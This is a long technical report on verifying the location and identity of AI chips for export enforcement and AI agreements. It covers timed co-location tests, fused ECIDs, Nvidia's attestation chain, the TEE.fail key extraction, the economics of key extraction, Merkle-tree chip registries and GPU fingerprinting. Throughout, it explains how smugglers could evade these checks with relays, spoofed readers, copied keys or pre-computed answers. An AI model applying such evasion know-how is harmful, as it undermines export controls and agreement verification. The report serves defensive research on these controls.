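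Large data exchanges could also conflict with other parts of an agreement on AI. The 2025 report on international agreements proposes dividing a data centre's chips into small pods, with links of perhaps 1 megabit a second between them, so that nobody can use the chips together for large training runs. Sending one product over such a link would take 2.4 hours, but sending a digest would take about a quarter of a millisecond, so the delay test could still work with longer rounds.

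### What the verifier must know about the network

The deadline depends on how long an exchange takes at an honest site, so the operator has a reason to exaggerate that time. If the operator persuaded the verifier that each exchange takes 5 milliseconds, half the chips could be 1,000 km from the rest and still finish on time.

The verifier therefore needs a map of the network showing the speed and delay of its links, and should measure the exchange time during a visit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a map is difficult to get remotely. A server can see its own connections, and a switch can see the devices plugged into it, but neither can see the whole cluster. Management software can produce a complete map, but it runs under the operator's control. Data centres also use different layouts and suppliers,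 so a verifier could not set one deadline for all of them.

An honest site may have slower links. If each swap took 50 microseconds instead of 5, the exchange would take 0.7 milliseconds, and the round in the middle row of the first table would take 2.9 milliseconds, giving a limit of 870 km. This limit is less precise but still useful for a site far from a prohibited border.

A distance of 10 km between two buildings adds only about 0.05 milliseconds to each round. At 200 km, the added time is 1 millisecond, and it would be better to test each building separately. The two tests must run at the same time, and the verifier can then add the two counts. If servers have no fast network between them, perhaps because they run small models independently, the verifier may have to test their chips one server at a time, with a landmark close by to show where each server is.

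Chip failures cause more trouble here than in a plain challenge, where only the failed chip's share of the work is lost. In a chain of rounds, every chip waits for the slowest one. O'Gara and colleagues note that failures are common enough in large clusters to matter. The verifier could let the operator replace a failed chip and repeat the interrupted round. Even with four extra minutes allowed, the deadline would be 859 seconds, still less than the 910 seconds that a group split by 1,000 km would need.

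### Training across several sites

AI developers are learning to train models over slow links, which might seem to undermine the test. Several clusters can each train a copy of the model on different data and occasionally average the changes. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a few compromised devices could carry these averages between clusters that are supposed to be separate. They expect this kind of training to improve, and developers already want to combine clusters at different sites.

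These methods work because training does not have to be exact. A developer can exchange data less often, use slightly outdated values and still get a good model, though not exactly the one a single cluster would have produced. The verifier's task must be computed exactly. If a chip starts a round with an outdated value, its digest is wrong, and so is everything computed from it. Progress in distributed training therefore shows that useful AI work can be spread out, but not that this task can be.

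An operator who fails the co-location test because the chips are in five cities may still be able to train a large model with them by using a method that needs fewer exchanges between chips. The verifier could not use the operator's own training run as the test, because the operator could switch to such a method.

### Puzzles that discourage outsourcing

Some cryptocurrency designers have also tried to prevent outsourcing, but to keep mining pool managers from concentrating power over the currency. A pool manager divides a proof-of-work search among many workers and shares the reward with them. "Nonoutsourceable" puzzles discourage this by letting a worker who finds a solution steal the reward.

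*A Survey on Consensus Mechanisms and Mining Strategy Management in Blockchain Networks* (2018) describes two puzzle designs that give a manager a reason not to hire workers he doesn't trust. The first makes the search independent of the block's contents, so a worker can replace the manager's contents and public key with his own without being detected. The second has an inner and an outer puzzle, and the inner solution can be used only with the worker's signature.

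The puzzles do not stop people from outsourcing the work to someone they trust. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) gives the example of cloud mining, in which customers pay a company to solve the puzzles on its own machines. The company could keep the rewards without leaving clear evidence, yet cloud mining has become popular.

A chip smuggler has even less to fear from whoever controls the distant chips. Those chips may belong to the smuggler or to a buyer who would get into trouble if the scheme came out, and a correct answer earns no reward worth stealing. A verifier could offer a bounty to anyone who proved that they had done the work for someone else. This might deter an operator from renting chips from strangers, but it would do little against partners in the same scheme.

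### Chips that vouch for one another

Reuel and colleagues also mention mutual attestation, in which chips verify one another's identities. Each chip would send a fresh random number to its neighbours, time their replies and sign a list of those that answered. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that the neighbour was within 1.5 km. Signing is slow, so the chips would have to do it outside the timed exchange, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol. Unlike a chain of matrix products, this method identifies individual chips and takes almost no computing time, but it requires a secret key in each chip.

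Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, who describes a similar technology. Neighbouring systems ping one another and detect if one of them leaves, so moving one undetected would require moving the whole group. The owner learns that the systems are together but not where they are.

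Showing that the chips are together would help against an operator who sells a few servers from a working data centre. It would be much less useful against the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, in which whole consignments went to China without being installed at the declared site, because the servers could still have shown that they were together after they arrived. At least some of the servers would also have to respond to timed challenges from a landmark.

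An operator could also use compromised chips to falsely confirm that absent chips are present. If 1% of the chips are compromised and the verifier randomly picks five chips to check each chip, all five will be compromised only about once in 10 billion checks. Random selection stops protecting against this if the operator finds an attack that is cheap to use on every chip of the same model.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of either method on an AI cluster, so the case for co-location tests rests on reasoning. Monfared and colleagues reported measurements on single GPUs, Reuel and colleagues presented both methods as possibilities, and Tehranipoor gave no test results in the article. For a first experiment, researchers could run the rounds on a few hundred GPUs in one building, with an artificial delay of 3 or 5 milliseconds between two halves of the network to simulate two data centres.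 They could then measure how reliably the finishing times distinguish the split cluster from the intact one.

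## Serial numbers, fused identifiers and signing keys

An operator who has sold his H100s could still pass a timed challenge with rented ones. To detect this, the verifier must be able to tell one H100 from another. The table lists four identifiers, starting with the easiest to copy.

| Identifier | Where it is stored | How the verifier reads it | What copying it takes | What would reveal a copy |
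|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | On the box, server, board or package | By eye or with a scanner | A label printer, or the original label | The chip doesn't run, or its internal number differs |
| Number reported by software | In the GPU, which passes it to the server | By asking the server | A change to the server's software | The inspector's own software gets a different answer |
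| ECID | In one-time fuses on the die | Through test pins on the circuit board | A device that answers in the chip's place | The number doesn't match the package or the registry |
| Secret key | In fuses that only the chip's security processor can read | It can't, but it can ask for a signature | Extracting the key from the chip, or stealing it at the factory | The key answers from two distant places at once, or an inspector asks to see the chip |

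### Labels and software

A printed label does not prove what it is attached to, because it can be moved or copied. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, people used a hair dryer to move labels onto replicas. Printing duplicate labels would have been even easier. A seller can also "remark" a cheap or used part by giving it the markings of a more expensive one. An inspector can catch a remarked GPU by switching it on and running the matrix and memory tests.

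The administrator of a running server can use a command to list each GPU's model, serial number and universally unique identifier (UUID). This helps an honest company take stock, but the operator controls the operating system that produces the list and, with a small software change, could make it show any GPUs they choose. An inspector on site can avoid this problem by starting the server from their own drive, but a remote verifier can't.

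### The number in the fuses

The ECID (electronic chip identifier) is part of the silicon. The factory burns it into one-time fuses while testing the wafer, before the dies are cut out and packaged, according to nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. A B200 package contains two GPU dies, so it should have two ECIDs, and a registry would have to record which dies share a package.

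An inspector reads the number without opening the package, by connecting a standard adapter to the test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. If the number belongs to a different model from the one printed on the package, somebody has re-marked the chip.

Changing the number is difficult because a blown fuse cannot be restored. If an intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, someone who could reach the programming circuit might change 100 to 101, but not 101 to 100. Even that could make a die from column 4 of the wafer look like its neighbour from column 5, since 100 and 101 are 4 and 5 in binary. The factory can prevent this by also burning in the number of zeros, which is two for 100 (10 in binary) and one for 101 (01 in binary). To change the count from 10 to 01, the forger would have to restore a fuse. This works for an identifier of any length, because blowing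 more of its fuses reduces the number of zeros, and the stored count cannot be lowered without changing at least one of its own 1s to a 0.

To write an arbitrary number, a forger would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit with specialised laboratory equipment. nacicankaya expects that a laboratory could detect this afterwards, even from traces left on the chip, but found no published work that demonstrates detecting tampering from such traces.

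Faking the reading is probably much easier than altering the fuses. An operator who modified the circuit board could put a small device behind the test pins that returns any number. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables the test port while a GPU is in confidential mode. An inspector who wanted both an ECID and an attestation would have to collect them at different times and make sure that nobody swapped the chip in between. The ECID is an industry standard, but Nvidia may not leave it readable on the boards it sells.

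### Why a secret key works at a distance

Anyone who has read a chip's identifier can report it later without having the chip. An operator could save the ECIDs of 10,000 GPUs to a file, sell the GPUs, and have a laptop send the ECIDs whenever the verifier requested them. Any readable identifier has this weakness, even one permanently fixed in the silicon. It identifies a chip only if the verifier trusts the person or device that reads it.

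A secret key avoids this weakness, because the chip has to sign a fresh random number each time. The laptop could store old signatures, but they would be useless for a new number. Suppose the operator had a chip sign a trillion random numbers before selling it. If the verifier's number is 128 bits long, the chance that it matches one of those trillion is about 3 in 10^27.

### Nvidia's attestation, step by step

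Nvidia built its attestation for cloud customers who want to know that a rented GPU is genuine before sending it private data. This arrangement, called confidential computing, encrypts the data on its way to the GPU and keeps the server's owner from reading it.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, calls it the identity key and writes that Nvidia keeps the matching public key but destroys every other copy of the private key. A verifier has to trust that Nvidia has done this. Nvidia also issues a signed certificate for each chip, stating that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.

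The identity key signs a certificate for an attestation key, which signs the reports. The chip derives the attestation key at each full reset from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A firmware update can limit the damage from a stolen attestation key, but not from a stolen identity key. After the update, the chip derives a new attestation key, and the verifier can refuse reports from the old firmware.

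A check goes roughly as follows, based on Nertney's description and on Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who studied the procedure on an H100:

1. The verifier draws a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU by way of the server.
2. The GPU puts the number in a report with 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with the attestation key.
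3. The server sends the verifier the report and five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the provisioner (the Nvidia authority that certifies devices), the model and the root.
4. The verifier checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because the operator could have supplied a false one.
5. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
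6. It checks the report's signature and makes sure that the report contains the random number it sent.
7. It compares the hashes with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver.

*GPU Claims*, the list of results that NVIDIA's software returns, also includes the device's identifier and whether debugging is on. A verifier who counts chips would add an eighth step, looking up the device in a registry.

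In ordinary use, the customer's program generates the random number, often on the server that holds the GPU. In an inspection, that server belongs to the prover, so the verifier has to supply the number. Nvidia's checking service stores each number for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same chip, but only if it reaches the same copy of the service, so the verifier should keep its own list of used numbers.

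Nertney and Mandakolathur describe confidential computing for Hopper GPUs (such as the H100 and H200) and Blackwell GPUs (such as the B200). The architecture check in *GPU Claims* lists "AMPERE or HOPPER", and Ampere is the older generation that includes the A100. But Nertney presents Hopper as the first generation capable of confidential computing, so a verifier shouldn't assume the full procedure will work on an A100. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's confidential mode also requires a similar mode in the server's Intel or AMD processor.

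They also had to infer part of the design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages because Nvidia has not published it. Nvidia's own sources conflict on which of two internal processors produces the attestation. A cloud customer who trusts Nvidia doesn't need these details, but a rival government that had to rely on the system would probably want to see the design.

### Tying the key to the computation

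A signed report shows that a GPU holds the right key. The verifier also wants to know that the same GPU did the work in a timed challenge. It can require the answers to come through the encrypted session that the GPU sets up. But the other end of that session is a program on the server's CPU, so the verifier has to know that nobody has tampered with the program.

For this reason, the CPU provides an attestation too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the remote verifier checks an Intel attestation of the program together with the GPU's report. Intel's service checks the CPU's part, forwards the GPU's part to Nvidia's service, and combines the results. A false CPU report can therefore undermine a genuine GPU report.

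Researchers showed in 2025 how to produce such false reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had estimated that a comparable setup would cost about $170,000. With the stolen key, they could sign false statements about programs on any CPU. They then presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI programs without the protections the attestation was supposed to guarantee.

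SecurityWeek and The Hacker News (2025) both correctly reported that the extracted keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, but the stolen key was Intel's, not Nvidia's. A genuine Nvidia GPU still had to sign the report somewhere, so an operator could use the attack to pass off a GPU in another city as one in his own server, but not to report 1,000 GPUs that didn't exist. If a landmark times the GPU's own signature, the distance limit still holds, as it does with any relay.

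Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot fix the problem in current CPUs with an update, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, some users have begun to check that their servers are in secure data centres, or to accept only CPUs on an approved list. These checks work for a customer who trusts the data centre, but in a chip inspection the data centre is under suspicion. A location check that relied on the CPU's attestation would also be circular. A safer arrangement is for the verifier to install its own guarded server on the premises and connect the GPUs to it during the test.

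### What Nvidia leaves out

Nertney's 2023 white paper and its 2025 update list the same threats. Confidential computing is meant to resist software attacks, restoring old firmware or replaying old data, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic physical attacks". It is not meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service, in which the operator cuts off the GPU's power or network connection.

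According to the white papers, basic attacks include tapping the connections between a processor and its memory. Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt the server's main memory, but Chuang and colleagues report that both companies consider the researchers' attack out of scope. A customer could therefore read Nvidia's list and conclude that the whole system resists an attack that the CPU makers do not claim to stop.

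Denial of service matters in an inspection because a remote verifier can't tell a broken GPU from one that the operator has unplugged or sold. The operator has to show any broken GPUs to an inspector.

A sophisticated attacker might try to open the GPU and extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* lists focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might make this possible. It doesn't report that anyone has extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU, but it proposes replacing keys with physical fingerprints in case someone does. Gu and colleagues consider the attack difficult because modern GPUs have many tightly packed layers and opening the package is quite likely to destroy the chip.

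### Would key extraction pay?

The risk of destroying the chip helps the verifier. A smuggler wants to leave the key at the declared site and sell the chip, which he can't do if extracting the key ruins the chip.

Suppose he pays V for each chip and can sell a working one for G. A fraction s of the chips survive the extraction, which costs c per chip, and developing the method costs F. His profit on n chips is

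n(sG − V − c) − F.

Let V be $30,000 and G $50,000, both round figures for illustration. If fewer than 60% of the chips survive, he loses money even when the extraction costs nothing. If 90% survive and c is $5,000, he makes $10,000 per chip. A method that cost $10 million to develop would then pay for itself after 1,000 chips.

People often defend hardware keys by pointing out that an attacker would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips. Under the formula, a high cost per chip or a low survival rate protects a consignment of any size, but a high development cost protects only a small one, and the alleged Supermicro scheme was not small. Profit may not matter to a government that wants the chips for itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, therefore distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups and governments when assessing how much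 protection is enough.

The argument fails altogether if one theft gives the attacker every key he needs, because s is then 1 and c is practically zero. This could happen in several ways.

- Someone steals the key with which Nvidia signs device certificates. The thief can then create new keys, certify them as belonging to genuine chips, and put them all in one ordinary computer.
- Someone copies the chips' private keys at the factory before Nvidia destroys them.
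- Someone finds a flaw that lets software read the key of any chip of a certain model.

A registry can prevent the certificate fraud if it records each chip's public key at the factory. Nvidia already keeps these keys. The thief can certify a new key for chip number 35, but that key won't match the one in the registry. If Nvidia had to revoke the stolen signing key, every certificate under it would become invalid, but the verifier could still use the registry to check signatures from honest operators' chips.

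The registry doesn't help if the attacker has the chips' real private keys, because the signatures would be valid. NVIDIA states that a device's identity key exists only on that device and that nothing else can access it. If a factory employee had kept copies of the keys, a remote check would not reveal it.

### Revocation and seals

Once Nvidia knows that a key is no longer secret, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and the chip then fails step 5. *GPU Claims* lists a separate warning for a certificate "on hold", which usually means a temporary suspension. A hold would suit a chip reported stolen while investigators look for it. But somebody has to discover the theft before Nvidia can act, and revocation doesn't stop a smuggled GPU from working. Its new owner can still train models in ordinary mode without asking for an attestation.

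Tamper-evident packaging is meant to make such discoveries more likely. Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. He compares this to the seals that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors use to show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material since their last visit. A seal over a GPU could likewise show whether anyone has tampered with the chip between inspections.

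When a smuggler sends an opened GPU abroad, the broken seal goes with it, leaving only an empty slot or a decoy at the declared site. The inspector therefore has to choose chips from the registry at random, ask to see them, check their seals, and have each one sign a fresh number and run a short test. If 1,000 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

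Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders can check. The cameras could show somebody removing a server between visits. Aarne says much of the technology exists in some form but still needs development and common standards before a government could require it or an agreement could rely on it.

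### Who keeps the registry

To use any identifier, the verifier needs to know which ones exist and where they should be. An entry in the registry might contain:

- the serial number and the ECID of each die in the package
- the public identity key
- the model
- the current holder and declared site
- whether the chip is working, broken or destroyed

Nvidia already has the beginnings of a chip registry in its public service that supplies device certificates. Nertney explains that customers can look up these certificates with an identifier embedded in every GPU. A certificate doesn't record who holds the chip or where it is, so the registry would have to add this information and update it after every sale.

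For export enforcement, the obvious keeper of the registry is Nvidia or the US Department of Commerce. Nvidia knows the chips best, but it earns money from sales that a strict registry might prevent. Under an agreement between rivals, China would accept neither. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend neutral verification authorities for chip manufacture, along with ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. A similar body could keep the registry. Ansari warns that hardware measures are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that this period is ending. With more factories, it is harder to be sure that the registry includes every chip.

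A registry reveals when an operator counts the same chip twice. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt send challenges at the same moment, and each receives a reply signed with the same key within 2 milliseconds. Each reply must have come from within 300 km of its landmark, and the cities are about 10,000 km apart, so at least two devices must hold the key. A serial number declared by two companies would be even easier to spot.

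It is less useful against smuggling. The operator uses the copied key to answer from the declared site, while the genuine chip is in a prohibited country, where its new owner has no reason to answer. The verifier sees one reply from one place, as it would with an honest operator. It would see a duplicate only if the new owner made a mistake such as using Nvidia's attestation service.

### A Merkle tree of eight chips

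Someone with access to the registry could also alter it. If an employee deleted 1,000 entries, nobody would look for those chips. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, protect its own record of chip IDs with a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree combines hashes so that one short value, the root, depends on every entry in a list. TSMC would publish a new root after each batch but keep the list secret.

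Take eight chips with the numbers 11, 24, 35, 48, 57, 63, 79 and 85. A real tree would use a strong hash function, but for this example let the hash of two numbers a and b be the last two digits of

7a + 3b + 5.

The hash of 11 and 24 is 54, because 77 + 72 + 5 = 154. Combining the numbers in pairs, then combining the results, gives the following tree.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Chip numbers | 11, 24, 35, 48, 57, 63, 79, 85 |
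| Hashes of pairs | 54, 94, 93, 13 |
| Hashes of fours | 65, 95 |
| Root | 45 |

TSMC publishes the root, 45. If an employee later changes chip 35 to 38, the hash of its pair changes from 94 to 15, the hash of its group of four from 65 to 28, and the root from 45 to 86. Anyone who kept the published root can see that the list has changed.

TSMC can also show that chip 35 was on the list without revealing the whole list. It gives the inspector 48, 54 and 95. The inspector hashes 35 with 48 to get 94, then 54 with 94 to get 65, then 65 with 95 to get 45, the published root. For a list of 10 million chips, the inspector would need only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each.

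The example reveals the number of a neighbouring chip, 48. A real tree would contain hashes of the chip numbers instead, with random padding added to each number before hashing. Without the padding, someone could guess likely combinations of lot, wafer and position and test each one against the hash.

TSMC can add new batches without changing old ones. Suppose it had published a root of 65 for the first four chips. When it publishes 45 for all eight, it also reveals 95. Anyone can then check that 65 and 95 combine to give 45, which shows that the first four entries are still in the list and unchanged. nacicankaya points out that Certificate Transparency, a public system, has used the same kind of tree since 2013 to record more than 2.5 billion website certificates.

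### What the root does not prove

The root proves that nobody has altered the list since TSMC published it, but not that the list was complete or correct to begin with. If TSMC had made a ninth chip and left it out, the root would still be 45. nacicankaya considers this unlikely, because somebody would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and keep it secret without a whistleblower revealing it. That argument is stronger for chips made several years ago than for chips made after an agreement has given governments a reason to hide them.

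Inspectors can test whether the list is complete by looking up chips found in other ways, such as customs seizures. A genuine TSMC chip with no entry would prove that the list is incomplete. If the list is sorted, TSMC can prove that a chip is missing from it. For example, to show that there is no chip 40, it shows that 35 and 48 are adjacent entries. If inspectors looked up 1,000 chips and found them all, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such chips were missing. This applies only to the kinds of chips that inspectors come across, and a state hiding a data centre would try to keep its chips away from customs.

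TSMC's list would record dies, but an inspectorate counts packages, and some dies fail later tests and never become GPUs. A dishonest employee at a packaging plant could record good dies as scrap and sell them without changing the root. To reveal this, the plant would have to publish its own record of which dies went into which packages and which it destroyed. Other manufacturers, including those in China, would need their own records.

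The root also doesn't show where a chip is now. nacicankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it passes the chip on. A smuggler would not sign the last handover, so the record would show him as the latest holder. Investigators would know to question him, but the record wouldn't show them where the chip is.

TSMC has not confirmed that it has the list. nacicankaya writes in the post's title that it "most definitely" does, but in the text that it does "in all likelihood". The inference is reasonable, since the ECID standard is more than ten years old and a factory needs to trace faults back to particular wafers, but the post cites no statement from TSMC. Its evidence of insider risk is also indirect, because it concerns people copying secrets from a screen, not changing a production database, though both require an insider.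 In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing trade secrets, and investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images.

If TSMC has the list, it could probably compute and publish a root in a day, and nacicankaya argues that it should do so before a dispute gives anyone a reason to doubt the record. Publishing it now would at least protect the entries for chips that TSMC has already made, including H100s and H200s that smugglers may have moved.

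## Physical fingerprints of individual GPUs

A secret key identifies a chip only while nobody else has a copy. Some researchers prefer to recognise a GPU by small physical differences that the factory did not intend and cannot reproduce. A hardware fingerprint is a measured pattern of such differences that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising processors, requires a fingerprint to be unique, so that two chips rarely share one, and stable, so that neither time nor deliberate interference changes it.

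### Why two chips of one design differ

Every H200 has the same design, but manufacturing introduces slight variations in transistor size and wire thickness. Some circuits are therefore a little faster than others, and the fast ones are in different places on each chip. Manufacturers also switch off parts of a die. Nvidia enables 142 of the 144 multiprocessors on the die of its L40 data-centre GPU, and the disabled pair can differ from one L40 to the next. These differences belong to a single chip, unlike the rounding errors that Monfared and colleagues use to recognise a model.

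A physically unclonable function (PUF) makes a chip's response to a challenge depend on these differences. In a well-known design, the arbiter PUF, two signals race along two paths through a row of switches. The verifier's challenge sets each switch to "straight" or "crossed", and a circuit at the end records which signal arrived first. Another chip of the same design has slightly different delays, so it gives different responses to some challenges. Even the manufacturer can't build a copy, because it can't control the delays that finely.

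*Building Trust in the Quantum Cloud with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2023) lists other sources of such patterns, including the speed at which memory cells lose their data and the values that appear in on-chip memory (SRAM) when the power comes on. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015), Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen searched ordinary PC parts for unadvertised patterns and found usable ones in Nvidia GPUs. But a start-up pattern is a single fixed answer that an owner can replay as easily as an ECID, so a remote verifier needs a function with many possible challenges.

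The verifier needs a record of the chip's correct answers because it cannot calculate them, as it can with a signature. During registration, before the chip is sold, the manufacturer or verifier runs the function with many different seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds to the chip and compares the reply with the stored result.

### DrawnApart

The best-known demonstration on ordinary GPUs is a privacy research paper, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022). It showed that a website could tell apart computers with identical hardware and software. The web page has the GPU draw several points at once. Most of the points are trivial to place, but one requires a long calculation, so the drawing takes as long as the processing unit handling that point needs to finish. The page repeats this with the long calculation assigned to a different point each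 time, and the list of drawing times is the fingerprint.

| Devices | Correctly identified | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650s, GPU's own timer | 95.8% | 10% |
| The same 10 PCs, timed by the browser | 70.0% | 10% |
| 23 PCs with Intel HD 4600 graphics, best timer | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Volunteers' own computers, ten collections of data from each | 9.2% | 0.05% |

To check that the fingerprints came from the silicon, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two PCs, and each fingerprint stayed with its original PC. When they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the fingerprints moved with the processors.

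The drop to 9.2% is partly due to the larger number of computers, but the volunteers also had other programs running, and the classifier had far less data about each machine. The result is still about 180 times better than guessing. That is enough to help an advertiser who combines it with other clues, but a chip inspector would need much higher accuracy.

Laor and colleagues also tried a faster method, in which the GPU's threads race to acquire a lock that only one can hold at a time. The order in which the threads acquired the lock identified ten PCs with 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds. *LockedApart*, by Laor and Oren, developed this into a method that needs no timer. On six PCs with GTX 1650s, it was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in the Chrome browser.

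### A race on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel applied a similar race to data-centre GPUs in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, which they presented at a workshop in 2026. Their function, which improves on one by Hohentanner and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The GPU runs a warm-up program.
2. In each round, a random number generator started from the verifier's seed picks one thread on each multiprocessor and a delay for that thread.
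3. After its delay, each chosen thread adds 1 to a counter that the whole GPU shares, and records the number it found there. The GPU handles these additions one at a time, so the number shows the thread's place in the order of arrival.
4. At regular intervals, all the multiprocessors wait for one another.
5. The GPU joins the recorded numbers into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

A different seed picks different threads and delays, so it produces a different race. Tee and Happel tested 16 seeds on 8 GPUs and found that the fingerprints for different seeds were clearly separate.

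The same GPU doesn't give exactly the same list every time, because some threads arrive almost together. The verifier therefore measures how far apart two lists are by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, which is called the L1 distance. Take a GPU with only three multiprocessors, A, B and C, and a race of two rounds:

| Fingerprint | Round 1 (A, B, C) | Round 2 (A, B, C) | Distance from the new run |
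|---|---|---|---|
| New run | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | |
| Chip X, registered | 1, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Chip Y, registered | 0, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 4 | 6 |

In round 2 of the new run, A and B arrived in the opposite order from chip X's registered run, which adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the distance between the two runs. Chip Y's registered run is farther from the new run, so the verifier concludes that the new run came from chip X.

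Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as registered and tried to identify the GPU from the other two, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the runs. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Because some runs were unusually noisy, they also tried using whichever of the two runs matched a registered fingerprint more closely. This identified the right GPU every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

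They needed no machine learning to do this, and the function runs as ordinary software on GPUs that Nvidia has already sold. But the lower limit of 98.5% matches the result for 240 successes in 240 independent trials, and 480 runs make 240 separate pairs. It describes how reliably another pair of runs would identify one of these 24 GPUs, not how well the method would work on thousands of others.

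### The cost of a list of seeds

As in a timed challenge, the verifier can use each seed only once per chip. A daily check for five years requires 1,826 seeds. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, registration takes

1,826 × 8 × 2.9 = 42,363 seconds,

or about 12 hours per chip. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $35, which is little compared with the price of an H200. A weekly check would reduce it to less than two hours. The manufacturer can also register many chips at the same time, so the inconvenience is mainly that each one has to spend half a day on a test bench.

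The list of seeds must stay secret. An owner who obtained it before selling a chip could run all 1,826 seeds in about an hour and a half, save the results, and answer every later check from a laptop. A thief who copied the registered fingerprints could do the same without ever having the chip. The method removes the secret key from the GPU but puts a large set of secrets in the registry, which may be easier to steal from than a GPU. The verifier could limit the damage by dividing the seeds among several organisations.

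### Too slow to measure distance

Tee and Happel propose that the verifier use the same exchange to check the chip's location. A landmark server would send the seed, time the reply and subtract the function's usual running time.

Because the function takes 2.9 seconds to run, even a small variation in its running time creates a large uncertainty in the chip's distance. Tee and Happel don't report the variation, but assuming it is 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond of round trip through fibre, that could hide about 2,900 km. A signal needs only about 200 milliseconds to travel through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back, so an owner who made the function 7% faster could put the chip almost anywhere.

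Tee and Happel recognise that both variation and optimisation could hide a longer distance. In the simplified code they print, for example, the warm-up doesn't depend on the seed, so an owner could easily save time by finishing it before the challenge arrived. The verifier should therefore request the warm-up first and send the seed only when the GPU is ready. A shorter race would also help. If a race took 150 milliseconds, as in the prototype by Laor and colleagues, a 1% variation would hide only 150 km, though a 10% speed-up would still hide 1,500 km.

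The verifier can't solve this by adding a separate ping, because the fingerprint wouldn't show which device answered the ping. A computer at the declared site could answer it while the real GPU ran the race abroad. An inspector in the room with the GPU can connect his own server to it, so the 2.9 seconds don't matter.

### From 24 chips to 100,000

Suppose the verifier receives a fingerprint and searches the whole registry for the closest match. Let q be the chance that any one wrong chip matches better than the right one. With N chips in the registry, the expected number of better but false matches is

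(N − 1) × q.

| Chance of a false match per wrong chip, q | False matches expected among 24 chips | Among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.023 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0023 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 | 0.01 |

A test on 24 chips can barely distinguish between these rows. If q, the chance that a given wrong chip matches better than the right one, were 1 in 10,000 and all comparisons were independent, there would still be a 58% chance that all 240 identifications among 24 chips were correct. With the same q, about ten wrong chips in a registry of 100,000 would match better than the right one.

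The evidence may be weaker still, because whether two chips resemble each other probably depends more on the chips than on the run. Twenty-four chips make only 276 pairs. Finding no lookalikes among 276 independent pairs would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.1% of pairs are lookalikes, so the large registry could still produce about 1,100 false matches. To show that q is below 1 in 10 million, researchers would need about 30 million pairs without a false match. About 7,750 chips would provide that many pairs, but researchers might need more chips because pairs that share a chip aren't fully independent.

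Using several seeds for each identification should make false matches rarer. If two chips had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of looking alike for each seed, they would have a 1 in a billion chance of looking alike for three seeds. The actual chance could be higher, because chips that look alike for one seed may well look alike for the next. Tee and Happel expect that more GPUs will require more fingerprints in both phases, and say that the method needs testing on more chips and seeds.

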